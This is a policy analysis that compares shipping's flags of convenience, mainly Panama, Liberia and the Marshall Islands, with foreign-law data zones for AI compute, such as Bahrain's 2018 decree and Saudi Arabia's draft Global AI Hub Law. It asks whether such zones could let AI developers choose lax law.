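# Flags of convenience in shipping as a precedent for jurisdiction-shopping AI compute

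## How ships and foreign data zones get their law

A flag of convenience is the flag of a state with which a ship's owner has no real tie. Critics of the practice use this term. The neutral term is open registry, a ship register that admits foreign-owned ships with few or no ties to the state. Panama and Liberia built the best-known open registries in the twentieth century, and more than half of the world's merchant fleet, by carrying capacity, now sails under the flags of such registries. An owner who registers a ship in one also chooses, within limits, the safety, crew and tax law that will apply on board. This is a form of jurisdiction shopping, which means choosing where to register, incorporate or operate because of the law that applies there.

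AI developers may eventually have a similar choice. According to DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia introduces a draft Global AI Hub Law* (2025), the Saudi communications regulator released a draft law in April 2025 for data centres that would be located in Saudi Arabia but operate under another country's law. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, an undated law-firm guide, lists the draft as not enacted and notes that it contains no scheme for regulating AI, despite its title. The question is whether such data centres could become open registries for computing power, and which of the remedies that other states developed against negligent flag states would still work there.

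### Why a ship needs a nationality

On land, territory determines which law applies, so a factory falls under the law of the state it stands in, whoever owns it. A ship on the high seas is in no state's territory, because under Article 89 of the United Nations (1982) Convention on the Law of the Sea no state may validly claim sovereignty over any part of the high seas. The convention therefore ties a ship's law to its registration. A ship has the nationality of the state whose flag it may fly, and on the high seas that flag state has exclusive jurisdiction over it, apart from exceptions in the convention and other treaties. Any state may be a flag state, including one without a coast.

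Maritimes Crimes' *How stateless vessels challenge maritime order under UNCLOS?* (2026) gives three reasons for ships to have a nationality. A ship without one would not fall under any single legal system. On the high seas it would fall under none, and no state would protect it. A ship with a nationality is always under one state's control, wherever it sails.

The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea does not strictly require a ship to have a flag, as Human Rights at Sea's *Stateless Vessels* (2021) points out, but custom requires a ship to have a nationality in order to use the high seas freely. The warships of any state may board a ship that they reasonably suspect of having none. The crew of a stateless ship lose whatever rights a flag state's law would have given them. Under Article 92 of the convention, other states may also treat a ship as stateless if it sails under more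 than one flag and switches between them for convenience.

Shipowners need a flag, and each state sets its own conditions for granting one, which makes a market in flags possible. The main restraint in the text is Article 91's requirement of a "genuine link" between the state and the ship, a term the drafters left undefined.

### Who may act against a ship

The flag state has most of the duties. Under Article 94, it must keep a register, assume jurisdiction over the master, officers and crew, and take measures on construction, seaworthiness, manning, labour conditions and the prevention of collisions. A qualified surveyor must examine each ship before registration and at intervals afterwards. Many flag states leave this work to classification societies, private bodies that often also issue certificates on the state's behalf. The flag state must conform to generally accepted international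 regulations, which gives the law of every flag a common minimum standard, at least on paper. A state with clear grounds to believe that a flag state has failed to control a ship may report the facts to that flag state, which must then investigate the matter itself.

Two other kinds of state have some authority over a ship because of where it is. One is the coastal state, off whose shore the ship is sailing. In its territorial sea, the belt of water nearest the land, it may make rules on navigation, pollution, fishing and customs, but foreign ships have a right of innocent passage, meaning passage that does not harm the coastal state's peace, good order or security. Article 21 of the United Nations convention also bars the coastal state from applying its own rules on the design, construction, manning or equipment of passing foreign ships, unless those rules give effect to generally accepted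 international standards. This limit matters a good deal for open registries because it leaves the construction and crewing of ships largely to the flag state.

The exclusive economic zone lies farther out. There, the coastal state has rights over natural resources and some jurisdiction over the marine environment. Part XII of the convention, the United Nations' *Protection and Preservation of the Marine Environment*, gives the state stronger powers against a polluting ship as the damage increases. If officials have clear grounds to believe that a ship has broken the pollution rules, they may ask for its identity and its last and next ports. They may inspect the ship if the discharge was substantial and the crew refuses to answer or gives answers that plainly contradict the facts. To detain it, they need clear objective evidence of a discharge that caused or threatened major damage.

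The port state, whose port a foreign ship enters, is in a much stronger position. It may set pollution requirements as a condition of entry if it publishes them. It may investigate and prosecute certain discharges far outside its own waters. It must also, as far as practicable, keep a ship from sailing if the ship's unseaworthiness threatens the marine environment. For pollution, these powers are the treaty basis for port-state control, in which the port state inspects foreign ships and detains them if necessary.

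Even in port, though, the flag state keeps some priority. Other states must accept its certificates as evidence of a ship's condition unless they have clear grounds for doubt. Inspectors must normally check the documents first and go further only if they are missing, inadequate or evidently wrong. If a port or coastal state prosecutes a foreign ship for pollution beyond its territorial sea, the flag state can halt the case by bringing corresponding charges within six months. The flag state loses that right if the coastal state has suffered major damage, or if it has itself repeatedly disregarded its duty to enforce the rules. The 1982 drafters evidently foresaw that some flag states would be negligent, but they still had other states normally start with the flag state's documents.

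### Compute, and why its location matters

Compute is the specialised chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI models. Developers train a model by passing large amounts of data through it and adjusting its internal values; running the finished model makes different demands. According to *Compute North vs. Compute South*, a 2024 study by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, large models are produced with hundreds or even thousands of chips in data centres that draw megawatts of power. The study cites an estimate that the compute behind frontier models, the most capable of their time, had been doubling about every six months, which is roughly a thirtyfold increase in two and a half years. The chips in a training run work on one model at once and exchange results throughout, which favours putting them close together. One expert interviewed for the study said that cloud companies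 want "a few super units" rather than capacity spread everywhere.

This concentration attracted regulators. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and hard to observe, whereas a large data centre has an address and an electricity supply, and officials can count the chips inside. A state could require developers to submit their algorithms and data sets to an audit before starting a training run on its soil. Lehdonvirta and colleagues say that territorial jurisdiction is the most enforceable kind and that all states have it, including small ones. They also identify two other ways to regulate developers, through jurisdiction over the companies themselves, which the United States has in many cases, and through jurisdiction over a market the companies want, which the European Union has. A state with neither might still regulate developers through the machines on its territory. Rules for machines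 on another state's territory are difficult to enforce, and other states may contest them.

Few states could regulate AI compute through data centres on their own territory when Lehdonvirta and colleagues took a census in October 2023. They counted the "cloud regions" (clusters of data centres whose capacity anyone can rent) of six large American and Chinese providers and found 187 in 39 countries. Of these, 101 regions in 30 countries offered the relevant Nvidia chips, and 49 of the 101 were in the United States and China. Only 17 countries offered chips of the two types best suited to training. Saudi Arabia had a single region with AI chips, of an older type more useful for running models. The census is now three years old and left out private clusters, chips that Google designs for itself, and the number of chips at each site, so it is a poor guide to where the largest sites are today.

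A finding from the interviews is probably less dated. Distance matters when a model answers users, because a voice assistant on a faraway server responds slowly, but it matters much less in training. Developers outside the United States could usually send their training work to American sites without a significant loss of performance, although some held data that had to stay in Europe. A developer without such constraints can train on another continent with little loss, and can choose the site based on price, electricity and law.

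### Data zones and the states around them

All of this applies only where a state applies its own law to the data centres on its territory. The exception is a data zone, which is a data centre, or a marked-off part of one, where another state's law applies wholly or partly. The Saudi draft calls much the same thing a "hub", which can be a standalone data centre or, according to Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025), a physically isolated and clearly demarcated section of one. A data embassy is a data zone set up for a foreign government's own data and services, usually by treaty. CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* applies "data embassy" to every Saudi hub, including those that would serve private customers. The narrow sense is more useful because a government's backup archive and a company's training run raise quite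 different problems.

A hypothetical company, Tern, has its registered office and managers in Canada and rents a hall in a data centre in Oman to train a large model. Under a hypothetical agreement between Oman and Portugal, Portuguese law governs what happens in the hall. Tern later sells the finished model to hospitals in Japan. In this example, Oman is the host state, on whose territory the data zone stands. Portugal is the guest state, whose law governs the zone or the content in it. Canada is the home state, where the developer is incorporated or managed. Japan is a market state, where people buy or use the model.

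Tern is also a third-country developer, because its managers are based in Canada, which is neither the host state nor the guest state. It resembles a foreign shipowner using an open registry, because it has chosen a law to which it has no other connection. If its managers were based in Lisbon, Portugal would be both the home state and the guest state. The hall would then keep a Portuguese company under Portuguese law while it worked abroad, which would resemble an ordinary national ship register.

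Tern can pick Portuguese law for the hall and still be subject to other countries' laws. Canada can regulate the company and its managers, and Japan can set conditions for the sale. States already apply their laws across borders. For example, Lehdonvirta and colleagues note that the US Cloud Act of 2018 lets American law enforcement agencies obtain warrants for data that American companies hold in any country.

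Inspection is less settled. Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies* reports that the Saudi draft makes a foreign state responsible for compliance with international legal requirements at a hub that serves that state alone. Mondaq's *Saudi Arabia Unveils Draft AI Law* reports that, at hubs where local providers serve foreign customers, the authorities of the foreign state whose law applies would handle oversight, investigation and enforcement concerning a customer's content. In both cases, the responsible officials are based in another country.

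| Who supplies | For a ship | For a data zone |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | No state on the high seas; the coastal or port state nearer land | Host state |
| Law | Flag state, with some rules from coastal and port states | Guest state, as far as the host state has withdrawn its own law |
| Inspection | Flag state, often through a classification society; port state when the ship calls | Guest state; host state where it has kept a right of entry |
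| Market | The states where the ship loads and delivers cargo, usually as port states | Market state, which may be far from the data zone |

The last row shows the largest difference. A cargo ship earns its money by entering ports, so the state that wants the cargo can usually inspect the ship itself. Tern's model reaches Japan over a network. Japanese officials can examine the model, but the hall where Tern made it is in Oman, under Portuguese law.

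### Two possible open registries

Critics of flags of convenience focus on one state, the flag state, which provides law but not territory. A data zone involves two states, a host state that provides the territory and a guest state that provides the law, and either can be lax.

A lax host state does not apply its own law and takes no interest in what replaces it. In the example, Oman would exempt the hall from its rules, keep its inspectors out, and offer land and electricity to whichever guest state signed an agreement. The harm this does depends on the guest state. If Portugal had strict rules on training and sent inspectors to check compliance, Tern would still be working under strict law, and the lack of Omani rules and inspections would matter little.

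A lax guest state lets developers with no real tie to it operate under its law and supervises them lightly. This is closer to an open registry, because the guest state, like a flag state, provides a legal affiliation and owes supervision in return. A careful host state could make up for some of the neglect by keeping its own safety rules in force and reserving the right to enter the zone. If the host has given up both, no one on site supervises the developers.

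Open registries have to apply international rules on ship safety, and bad ones are usually criticized for failing to enforce them. States have not agreed on comparable technical rules for training AI models, so a guest state with no statutes on the subject could supervise its data zones diligently and still require almost nothing of the developers inside. However, it is not obvious what a guest state would gain by offering its law to developers with no ties to it. A ship registry collects fees, while much of the investment in a data zone would go to the host state.

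A host state has a firmer hold on a data centre than any port state has on a ship, if it chooses to use it, because the data centre cannot move. A port state's powers take effect mostly when a ship has come into port voluntarily, and an owner who fears the inspectors in one port may be able to trade through another. Whatever Oman has promised Portugal, it can still send police into the hall or cut the power, though doing so would alarm every other tenant. But Tern can copy its half-trained model to a data zone in another country and continue training there. A ship may not change its flag during a voyage without a real transfer of ownership or change of registry, and no comparable rule holds a developer to one data zone for the length of a training run.

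## Panama and Liberia: how two states built open registries

Panama began registering foreign-owned ships in 1919 and confirmed the policy by law in 1925. It had seceded from Colombia in 1903 with American backing, and had signed a treaty giving the United States control of the canal zone and the authority to intervene militarily. Liberia, which opened its own registry in 1948, began as a settlement that an American charity founded for freed slaves. The historian Rodney Carlisle traced the origins of both registries in a 1981 book, *Sovereignty for Sale*. His *Second Registers* (2009) reports that the founders first had American owners in mind and that owners from the rest of the world came later.

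Some of the first shipowners to use Panama's registry wanted to escape particular American laws. In the 1920s owners moved several passenger ships to the Panamanian flag to avoid Prohibition, according to Seafarers' Rights International's *History and role of the Flag State*. The Seamen's Act of 1915, which regulated working hours, pay and food on American ships, also did not apply under Panama's flag.

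Other owners feared losing their ships. After the First World War Germany had to surrender its sea-going merchant fleet as reparations, and the American company Standard Oil stood to lose its German subsidiary's tankers. Standard Oil transferred four of them to a new company in Danzig, a self-governing city-state under League of Nations protection, and the Reparations Commission accepted that Danzig ships were exempt. The Danzig fleet grew to about 32 tankers, according to Carlisle's *Danzig*. The company named the earliest ones after local places and many of the later ones after Standard Oil executives, which Carlisle reads as a sign that it no longer felt the need to pretend it had ties to the city. In 1935 it moved the remaining 25 to Panama. Early in the Second World War many American owners similarly used Panama's flag to trade in the European war zone while the United States was neutral.

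### Stettinius and the Liberian laws of 1948

*The “American Century” Implemented* (Carlisle, 1980) reports that by the end of that war Panamanian officials were demanding so much in private payments that there was room for a competing registry. Edward Stettinius, a former US secretary of state, had founded a company to develop the Liberian economy, and a ship registry became one of its main services. In 1948 Liberia passed three laws that, according to *Selling the Flag* (Gardner, 2022), established the registry and created loose corporate and tax rules to attract foreign investors.

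American officials saw Liberia's corporation law in draft. In October 1948 Roger Foster, general counsel of the US securities regulator, the SEC (1948), sent the State Department his personal comments on it. Stettinius's company had apparently adapted Delaware's law, which already gave managers a great deal of freedom, and loosened it further. A bare majority of votes could approve a merger, whereas Delaware required two thirds. Companies did not have to publish periodic financial reports, which most American states required in some form. One section authorised a private firm, the International Trust Company of Liberia, to act as resident agent for every Liberian corporation. Foster warned that shares in such companies could become "traps for the unwary" if sold to the American public. He also thought corporate investors could look after themselves and would presumably prefer few restrictions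 on managers.

In March 1949, the tanker *World Peace*, owned by the Greek shipowner Stavros Niarchos, became the first ship to fly the Liberian flag. Liberia passed Panama in gross tonnage in 1955, according to *Sharing Our Milestones*, a history by LISCR, the registry's current administrator.

### What an owner bought

Owners who changed flags often moved the shipowning company abroad as well. A guide for lawyers by the International Trust Company of Liberia, which gives the law as of July 1974, explains how to form a Liberian company. A lawyer could choose a model charter and have instructions cabled to Monrovia, and the company would exist within about 48 hours. The trust company provided the founders and first directors at no extra charge, and these directors customarily resigned at once. The owner could take bearer shares, which belong to whoever holds the paper. The company did not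 have to record later changes of directors in a public register, file annual accounts or hire an auditor. It could keep its records and hold its meetings in any country, and its only necessary connection with Liberia was the trust company.

Forming a company cost at least $615, with $115 going to the government and $500 to the trust company. Each later year cost $250, with $100 for the government and $150 for the trust company. The trust company therefore kept about four fifths of the first payment and three fifths of the later ones. Stettinius had agreed on a similar split for the venture as a whole, with 25 percent of the revenue going to the Liberian government, 10 percent to social programmes in Liberia, and the rest to his corporation.

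Liberia charged such a company no income tax if foreigners living abroad held more than half of its shares and it earned its income outside the country, as a ship in foreign trade normally does. The owner paid separate fees to register the ship, including one based on tonnage, and could then hire a crew from any country.

Flag states often supervised their ships laxly. Carlisle notes that many open registries had no inspectors of their own or chose not to hire a firm to do the work. Much of the administration also took place outside the flag state. According to i-law, a legal database, Liberia has delegated both its ship and its company registry to commercial firms in the United States from the beginning. An owner could therefore register under Liberian law through an American company without dealing with anyone in Liberia.

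### What the flag saved

The large savings were in crews and tax. According to Carlisle, crews accounted for about 25 percent of the running costs of a ship under the ordinary Norwegian flag in the 1980s. An owner who replaced a Norwegian crew with one at half the price would have cut running costs by an eighth. The American container company SeaLand had 28 of its 63 ships under foreign flags in 1999 and saved up to $3.5 million a year on each.

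Carlisle reports that in 1999 the cruise operator Costa Crociere decided to move six ships from the Liberian flag to Italy's new second register, a separate national register with looser rules. The standard Italian tax on profits was about 50 percent, and the second register charged 7.4 percent. Liberia charged nothing under the rules in the trust company's guide, although an owner would still owe fees and any tax due elsewhere. The second register also required only six EU citizens in each crew. In 1995 the chairman of the Italian shipowners' association had complained of the "crippling" cost of all-Italian crews. Costa's chief executive expected operating costs on the second register to be about the same as under the Liberian flag.

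Registration fees mattered much less. In 1993 a maritime consultant calculated that the Isle of Man had the cheapest register for large tankers. Panama and Liberia charged much more and still had far more tonnage. Carlisle explains that the Isle of Man insisted on safe, properly maintained ships, and that many owners preferred to pay more for less regulation. The comparison shows that a registry could charge more than a strict competitor and keep its customers, but it does not prove that owners were paying for laxity, because Panama and Liberia were also much better established.

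### Why the United States allowed it

The American government had a military reason to accept American owners registering their ships abroad. During the Second World War it had controlled a vast fleet under many foreign flags through charters and other arrangements. In the Cold War officials turned this experience into a doctrine of "effective United States control". American owners could hire cheaper crews by using friendly registries, such as those of Panama and Liberia, and the military expected to be able to requisition or charter their ships in wartime.

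American unions fought the arrangement. They tried and failed to bring American-owned ships flying the two flags under the jurisdiction of the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency for disputes between unions and employers. The doctrine also relied on Panama and Liberia remaining friendly. When politics in both countries repeatedly turned against the United States, American officials began to doubt that they could count on the ships.

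### The growth of the fleets

Panama had more than 3 million gross registered tons by 1948, according to Flags of the World, a hobbyists' site. By 1956 Panama, Liberia, Honduras and Costa Rica together had 11 million. Liberia overtook the United Kingdom as the world's largest register in the late 1960s.

More recent statistics use deadweight tons (dwt), which measure how much a ship can carry. The 2005 figures below are Carlisle's, and those for the start of 2026 come from *Maritime and other transport* (2026), a data page by UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body. The shares are calculated from UNCTAD's total of 2.5 billion dwt for the world fleet.

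| Registry | 2005, million dwt | 2026, million dwt | Share of world capacity, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberia | 76 | 447 | about 18% |
| Panama | 178 | 350 | about 14% |
| Marshall Islands | 38 | 318 | about 13% |

The three largest open registries held about 40 percent of the world's tonnage in 2009. Their share was 45.1 percent in 2025, according to The Maritime Executive's *Big Three* (2026), and is roughly the same in 2026. The ten largest open registries together have 55 percent, according to ISL's *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag*. Hardly any of this tonnage belongs to people in the flag states. In 2005 Carlisle put the share of Panamanian and Liberian tonnage owned by the two countries' nationals at zero.

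### How the administrator left Liberia

The Marshall Islands owe their place in the table to International Registries, Inc. (IRI), the American company that Stettinius's firm had become and that ran Liberia's registry. These Pacific islands had been under American administration until 1986, when a compact with the United States gave them control of their domestic affairs and left their defence to Washington. IRI worked with the new government to set up a registry there in 1992. The Marshall Islands gave assurances that the American military could use the ships, which made their flag a more dependable version of what Panama and Liberia had once offered.

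Liberia was meanwhile in civil war. In 1996 the American company Overseas Shipholding Group moved 27 ships from Liberia to the Marshall Islands, citing the political situation. The Liberian government threatened to sue IRI over the losses and did not renew the fifty-year contract that Stettinius had arranged. On 1 January 2000 a new American firm, the Liberian International Ship and Corporate Registry (LISCR), took over. OffshoreAlert's *The International Trust Company of Liberia et al v. Lester S. Hyman* (1999) records that IRI and its affiliates had fought the newcomers in a federal court in Delaware. LISCR still manages both registries alone, according to Chambers and Partners' *Shipping 2026*.

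Although Liberia kept the name and the flag, IRI still had its experience and its relations with shipowners, and could offer both under another state's law. Liberia's fleet shrank from 73.1 million dwt in 2002 to 68.4 million a year later, while the Marshall Islands' fleet grew from 18.1 million to 21.8 million. Liberia later recovered, so a registry could survive losing its administrator. But a flag state that depended on a private firm for its maritime revenue could not easily discipline that firm.

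### Registry money under Charles Taylor

Charles Taylor, Liberia's president from 1997, supported rebels in neighbouring Sierra Leone. In 2001 the United Nations appointed a panel of experts to investigate breaches of its sanctions on his government. Liberia's ship registry then had 1,734 ships and supplied about 25 percent of government revenue, according to *Expert Panel on Liberia Presents Report to Security Council* (2001). The panel described the country's maritime commissioner and his bureau as "little more than a cash extraction operation" that financed secret spending, including on evading sanctions.

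The panel identified four payments that LISCR made in 2000 to accounts outside the government. Two of them, totaling $925,000, went through San Air General Trading in the United Arab Emirates, according to FreightWaves' *U.N. Report Says Liberia Used Register Earnings to Buy Arms*. The panel also recommended grounding San Air's aircraft.

Nobody could establish how much money had disappeared in total. Reuters' *UN Panel Says Liberia* (2002) reported that auditors had not examined the bureau's books since 1988. When panel members asked to see the accounts, officials told them that the generator had broken down. Figures from the finance ministry, the central bank and LISCR did not match. In 2002 the Security Council responded with an audit regime for the registry. The commissioner denied any part in arms deals. According to MarineLink's *LISCR Calls for UN Audit* (2003), LISCR itself called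 for a United Nations audit in 2003, and a later panel corrected a report that had confused the company with the maritime bureau. The correction stated that the report's allegations concerned the former government.

Reuters put the registry's contribution to the Liberian budget at about $18 million a year, or a little over $10,000 per ship. This was a minor expense for a shipowner, but Liberia's government was so poor that the payments made up a quarter of its income. The ships did not need to visit the country.

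### Norway's second register and the union list

Older maritime states lost ships, jobs and tax revenue to the open registries, and from 1984 several of them set up second registers, some under the flag of a dependency. Between 1983 and 1987 the Norwegian-flagged fleet shrank from 34.5 to 10.7 million dwt, and the number of Norwegian merchant seamen fell from 18,500 to 9,500. In July 1987 a Labour government opened the Norwegian International Ship Register, which let owners employ foreign seafarers on Norwegian labour terms.

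Observers credited the register with preventing a national economic disaster, but it did not keep shipowners for long. The share of Norwegian-owned tonnage under one of the two Norwegian registers fell from about 58 percent in 1997 to about 28 percent in 2007. In Denmark, which had a similar register, the share fell from about 58 to 45 percent over the same decade. In Italy, by contrast, the foreign-flagged share of the fleet shrank from 36 to 28 percent. A state could slow the departures by relaxing its own rules to match part of what Panama and Liberia offered.

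Unions responded to open registries with boycotts. The International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF), a London-based confederation of seafarers' and dockworkers' unions, keeps a list of registries it considers flags of convenience. When the ITF lists a registry, its member unions know to boycott that registry's ships where they can, unless the owners have reached an agreement with a union. The ITF decides which registries to list mainly on labour grounds. Some open registries with fair labour practices have stayed off the list, while the ITF added the Spanish second register in 1993 and the German one in 1995 after protests from national unions. Norwegian unions had not asked for a listing by early 1995, and the ITF did not list Norway's register.

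A listing could hurt a ship's owners. Dockworkers in the Danish port of Aarhus boycotted the *Sea Nordic*, a ship on the German second register, and it left port half loaded. Its owners later signed a union agreement and paid about $100,000 in back pay and ITF expenses. The unions didn't need a government to act, but they did need a port where the ship had to load.

### The case for open registries

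Defenders say that open registries make trade cheaper. When shipping lines compete for cargo, some of what they save on crews and tax should reach customers as lower freight rates, though owners can keep more of it where competition is weak. Seafarers from poorer countries also benefit. In 2010 the secretary-general of the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, credited open registries with letting owners recruit more widely, so that developing and newly industrialised countries now supply most of the world's seafarers. Unions in richer countries see the same change as a loss of jobs and bargaining power. Both sides are right about the facts, and they disagree partly about whose wages should count.

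The other argument is that large registers no longer tend to be poor-quality ones. The International Chamber of Shipping, a shipowners' association, rates flag states on 19 criteria, including port inspection records and treaty ratification. The five largest open registers (the Bahamas, Liberia, the Marshall Islands, Malta and Panama) each had at most one potential negative indicator in the latest edition, according to MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026). The shipowners have an interest in this result, and ratifying a treaty is easier than enforcing it. Inspectors' rankings are less uniform. Lloyd's List, a shipping newspaper, reports that Panama is on the Asia-Pacific inspection group's white list, for flags with good records, but on its European counterpart's grey list, the middle tier.

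Still, the large registries have clearly moved away from the worst end of the market. Carlisle attributes part of Liberia's slow growth after 2002 to its attempt to choose ships more carefully and improve its inspection ranking. Today's registries deserve credit for the improvement, but port states had first made a bad record expensive by delaying ships and publishing inspection results.

### What an open registry needs

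Light regulation alone does not attract customers, because any recognised state can promise it. Gardner contrasts Liberia's ship registry, which remained one of the largest in the world through the civil wars, with the country's failed attempt to become a tax haven.

An owner could change the law that governed a ship without changing its routes or customers, because foreign ports continued to admit it. Owners saved on crews and tax every year. The United States, which had the most influence over the first owners, saw a military use for the system and did not stop it. American administrators kept the Liberian registry open while the state was collapsing. Liberia needed the money enough to accept a modest sum per ship.

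A guest state for data zones could reproduce some of this. It could sell its law through a private agent abroad, and judging by Liberia's budget, a small state might want to, even if most of the investment went to the host state. The guest state would then be the lax party, as Liberia was. Finding customers would be harder. A developer who rents a hall under foreign law does not save on crew wages as a shipowner does, so the gain would have to come from lower taxes or lighter duties on training and liability. Few developers would pay to avoid such duties until complying with them at home became expensive.

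## Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law and its forerunners

Liberia offered its law to shipowners from anywhere, whereas the first data embassy served a single government that wanted to keep working if an attack disabled its computers at home.

In 2007 attackers, reportedly Russian, took Estonian government and bank websites offline (Fawcett, Jhala and Osman, *Diplomatic immunity for data*). Ten years later Estonia signed an agreement with Luxembourg and put servers in a data centre that Luxembourg's government owns. The legal scholar Mando Rachovitsa writes that the treaty gives the centre diplomatic status, which is how Estonia keeps control of it on foreign soil (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Rachovitsa on the Data Embassy Model*, 2026). Monaco made a similar agreement with Luxembourg in 2021 (World Economic Forum, *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty*, 2026).

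Each treaty covers one government and no private customers. Estonia, the guest state, owns the servers and is their only user, so it would be the main victim if it supervised them laxly. Luxembourg has given up some authority over the site, but no AI developer can take advantage of that.

### Bahrain and Abu Dhabi

Bahrain's *Legislative Decree No. 56 of 2018* opened a similar arrangement to companies. Any public or private body that validly exists under the law of a designated foreign state can rent cloud computing in a designated Bahraini data centre. The customer's content then falls under the laws and exclusive jurisdiction of the state where the customer is "domiciled, constituted or established". Bahrain's Council of Ministers designates the foreign states by regulation, so the two governments do not need a treaty.

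The foreign state's courts and authorities can order a provider in Bahrain to disclose, preserve or give access to a customer's content. The provider must send Bahrain's attorney general a copy of the order. Once the order is final, Bahraini officials must enforce it if the foreign state asks, so Bahrain both withdraws its own law and carries out the foreign state's orders. The Council of Ministers can drop a state or a data centre from the list, but the decree still applies to it for 120 days.

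The decree's definition of customer content includes any "computational results" that a customer derives from the service. On a plain reading, this covers a trained AI model. A developer from a designated state could therefore probably train a model in Bahrain that would fall under the jurisdiction of the courts of the developer's own state.

The decree had little effect at first. Fawcett and colleagues point out that Bahrain had not designated any state or data centre by March 2020, although Amazon Web Services had opened three data centres there in July 2019. Bahrain accepted Swiss jurisdiction in 2022. Its digital government agency, iGA, later announced grants to Italy, in *Italian Republic Granted Sovereignty Over Data in Bahrain-based Cloud Computing Centers* (2025), and Bermuda, in *In line with the Visit of the Prime Minister of Bermuda* (2026). Cyprus received the same rights under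 a memorandum, according to iGA's *Bahrain and Cyprus sign data sovereignty initiative to strengthen cooperation*, and OGN News' *Malaysia granted sovereignty over Bahrain cloud subscriber data* (2025) reports that Bahrain promised them to Malaysia. Bahrain also decided to make Saudi Arabia a guest, with sovereignty over the data of Saudi companies in Bahraini data centres, according to the Daily Tribune's *Saudi Arabia given sovereignty over subscriber data, partnership in cargo centre*.

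Bahrain announced the Italian and Bermudian grants during visits by the two heads of government, and neither announcement names a company that has moved data to Bahrain under the decree. The list of guest states is growing, but there is no public evidence of how much computing takes place under their laws.

Bermuda, a British territory, is presumably on the list because the decree also admits territorial units with their own laws. Many businesses that operate elsewhere have their legal seat there, so Bermudian law could govern the content of developers who have never worked on the island. Bermuda would be the lax party if it let these developers in and then ignored them, though nothing suggests that it has tried to attract them.

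In 2026 the Abu Dhabi technology company G42 began offering "digital embassies" of its own, apparently for governments, judging by the name. A company can give a customer a separate hall and promise to follow its instructions, but only the United Arab Emirates can exempt the building from Emirati law. The Emirates' agreement with each guest state would therefore determine whether private developers could operate there under foreign law. According to Nighat's *Data embassies* (2026), India has been exploring such an arrangement with the Emirates.

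### The progress of the Saudi draft

Saudi Arabia's finance minister said at Davos in January 2025 that his government was preparing rules for data embassies, according to Reed Smith. The communications regulator, CST, published the draft Global AI Hub Law on 14 April and took comments for a month. In its announcement, CST (2025) presented the law as a way to attract investment in data centres and AI.

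The law would take effect sixty days after publication in the official gazette, but the government does not appear to have published it. The news site Semafor reported in January 2026 that the draft had not become law. In the same month, Bahrain's finance minister described his country as the only one with a data embassy law, according to Arab News' *Bahrain still the only country with a ‘Data Embassy’ law* (2026). The World Economic Forum and Nighat still referred to a draft later in the year, and there was no sign of enactment by early December. What follows therefore describes a proposal, which the government could still change or drop.

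The draft is only ten pages long, and CMS notes that the term "AI" appears only once, in the title. Articles 3 to 8 create three kinds of data zone, called private, extended and virtual hubs. Article 9 covers termination, and Article 10 covers the authority that would run the scheme. The draft uses "guest country" for a state that has signed a treaty with Saudi Arabia and "designated foreign state" for one that Saudi Arabia has merely approved. This report calls both guest states because both supply the law.

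### Private, extended and virtual hubs

| | Private hub | Extended hub | Virtual hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Guest state | Private company that Saudi Arabia has approved | Saudi-incorporated company that Saudi Arabia has approved |
| Users | Guest state only | The operator or its subscribers | The provider's customers |
| Governing law | Guest state's | Guest state's | For content, that of an approved state where the customer is domiciled or incorporated |
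| Agreement | Treaty | Treaty, plus an agreement between the operator and the Saudi authority | Saudi approval of the provider and the foreign state; no treaty needed |
| Who answers for breaches | Guest state | Operator, with a guarantee from the guest state | Foreign state's courts and authorities, for content |

Articles 3 and 4 cover private hubs, which closely follow the Estonian model. The guest state runs the hub and is responsible for it, while Saudi Arabia protects the site and supplies the resources it needs. According to Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with ‘AI hub’ law*, the hub's staff, premises, communications, data and technology would have immunities, and the treaty would determine their extent. Saudi officials could enter only to deal with critical threats such as a fire or a national emergency (O'Connell, 2025, *KSA*).

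Under Articles 5 and 6, a private company runs an extended hub under the guest state's law. The company is fully responsible for managing the hub and must follow international standards on data protection and cybersecurity, and the guest state must guarantee its compliance. According to the law firm Al Tamimi's *Saudi Arabia Unveils Draft AI Law* (2025), the provisions for private hubs also apply to extended hubs unless the parties agree otherwise, which could extend diplomatic-style protection to a commercial data centre. CMS finds the wording on this point less clear for extended hubs than for private ones. Outside the hub, the operator remains subject to Saudi law unless specifically exempted.

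Lawyers disagree about whom an extended hub would serve. O'Connell reads the draft as covering a company that hosts data for the guest country. Clyde & Co reads it as letting the operator host data for itself or its own subscribers, whether or not the data comes from the guest country. CST's announcement supports the wider reading, because it describes both extended and virtual hubs as a way for large AI and cloud companies to host their customers from around the world. The difference matters for jurisdiction shopping because a developer with no ties to the guest state probably couldn't use the hub on O'Connell's reading, but could subscribe on Clyde & Co's.

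Articles 7 and 8 provide for virtual hubs, the type closest to Bahrain's model. A Saudi company runs the data centre, and different customers' content inside it can fall under different foreign laws. If Saudi Arabia had approved both states, a German company's files could fall under German law while a Malaysian company's files in the same building fell under Malaysian law.

A provider may designate only the law of a state where the customer is domiciled or incorporated, so it cannot choose one convenient law for all its customers. Incorporation is the easier link to acquire, since a developer can form a company in a state where it does no other business. A company domiciled in one state and incorporated in another may also have a choice between the two laws, because the published summaries do not mention an order of priority.

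The draft, as quoted by Pinsent Masons, gives the foreign state "exclusive jurisdiction, responsibility and liability" over the content. That state's courts and authorities can issue binding orders, which Saudi officials would help to enforce. But the draft does not require a treaty with the foreign state, so Saudi Arabia could in principle approve that state's law for virtual hubs without any promise from it to supervise the data centres. A flag state receives an application for each ship, whereas a state whose law is approved for virtual hubs might become responsible for content abroad without knowing which companies had put it there.

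### The powers that Saudi Arabia keeps

Saudi Arabia would control access to the hubs through the authority under Article 10, which would approve guest states, operators and providers, keep a register of all hubs and monitor their compliance with international standards on data security, privacy and lawful conduct. A careful host could therefore refuse a guest state with a poor record before any developer moved in. A shipowner needs no such approval from a third state to fly the Liberian flag. As O'Connell describes it, the register would list the hubs, the foreign states and the agreements, but not the hubs' customers.

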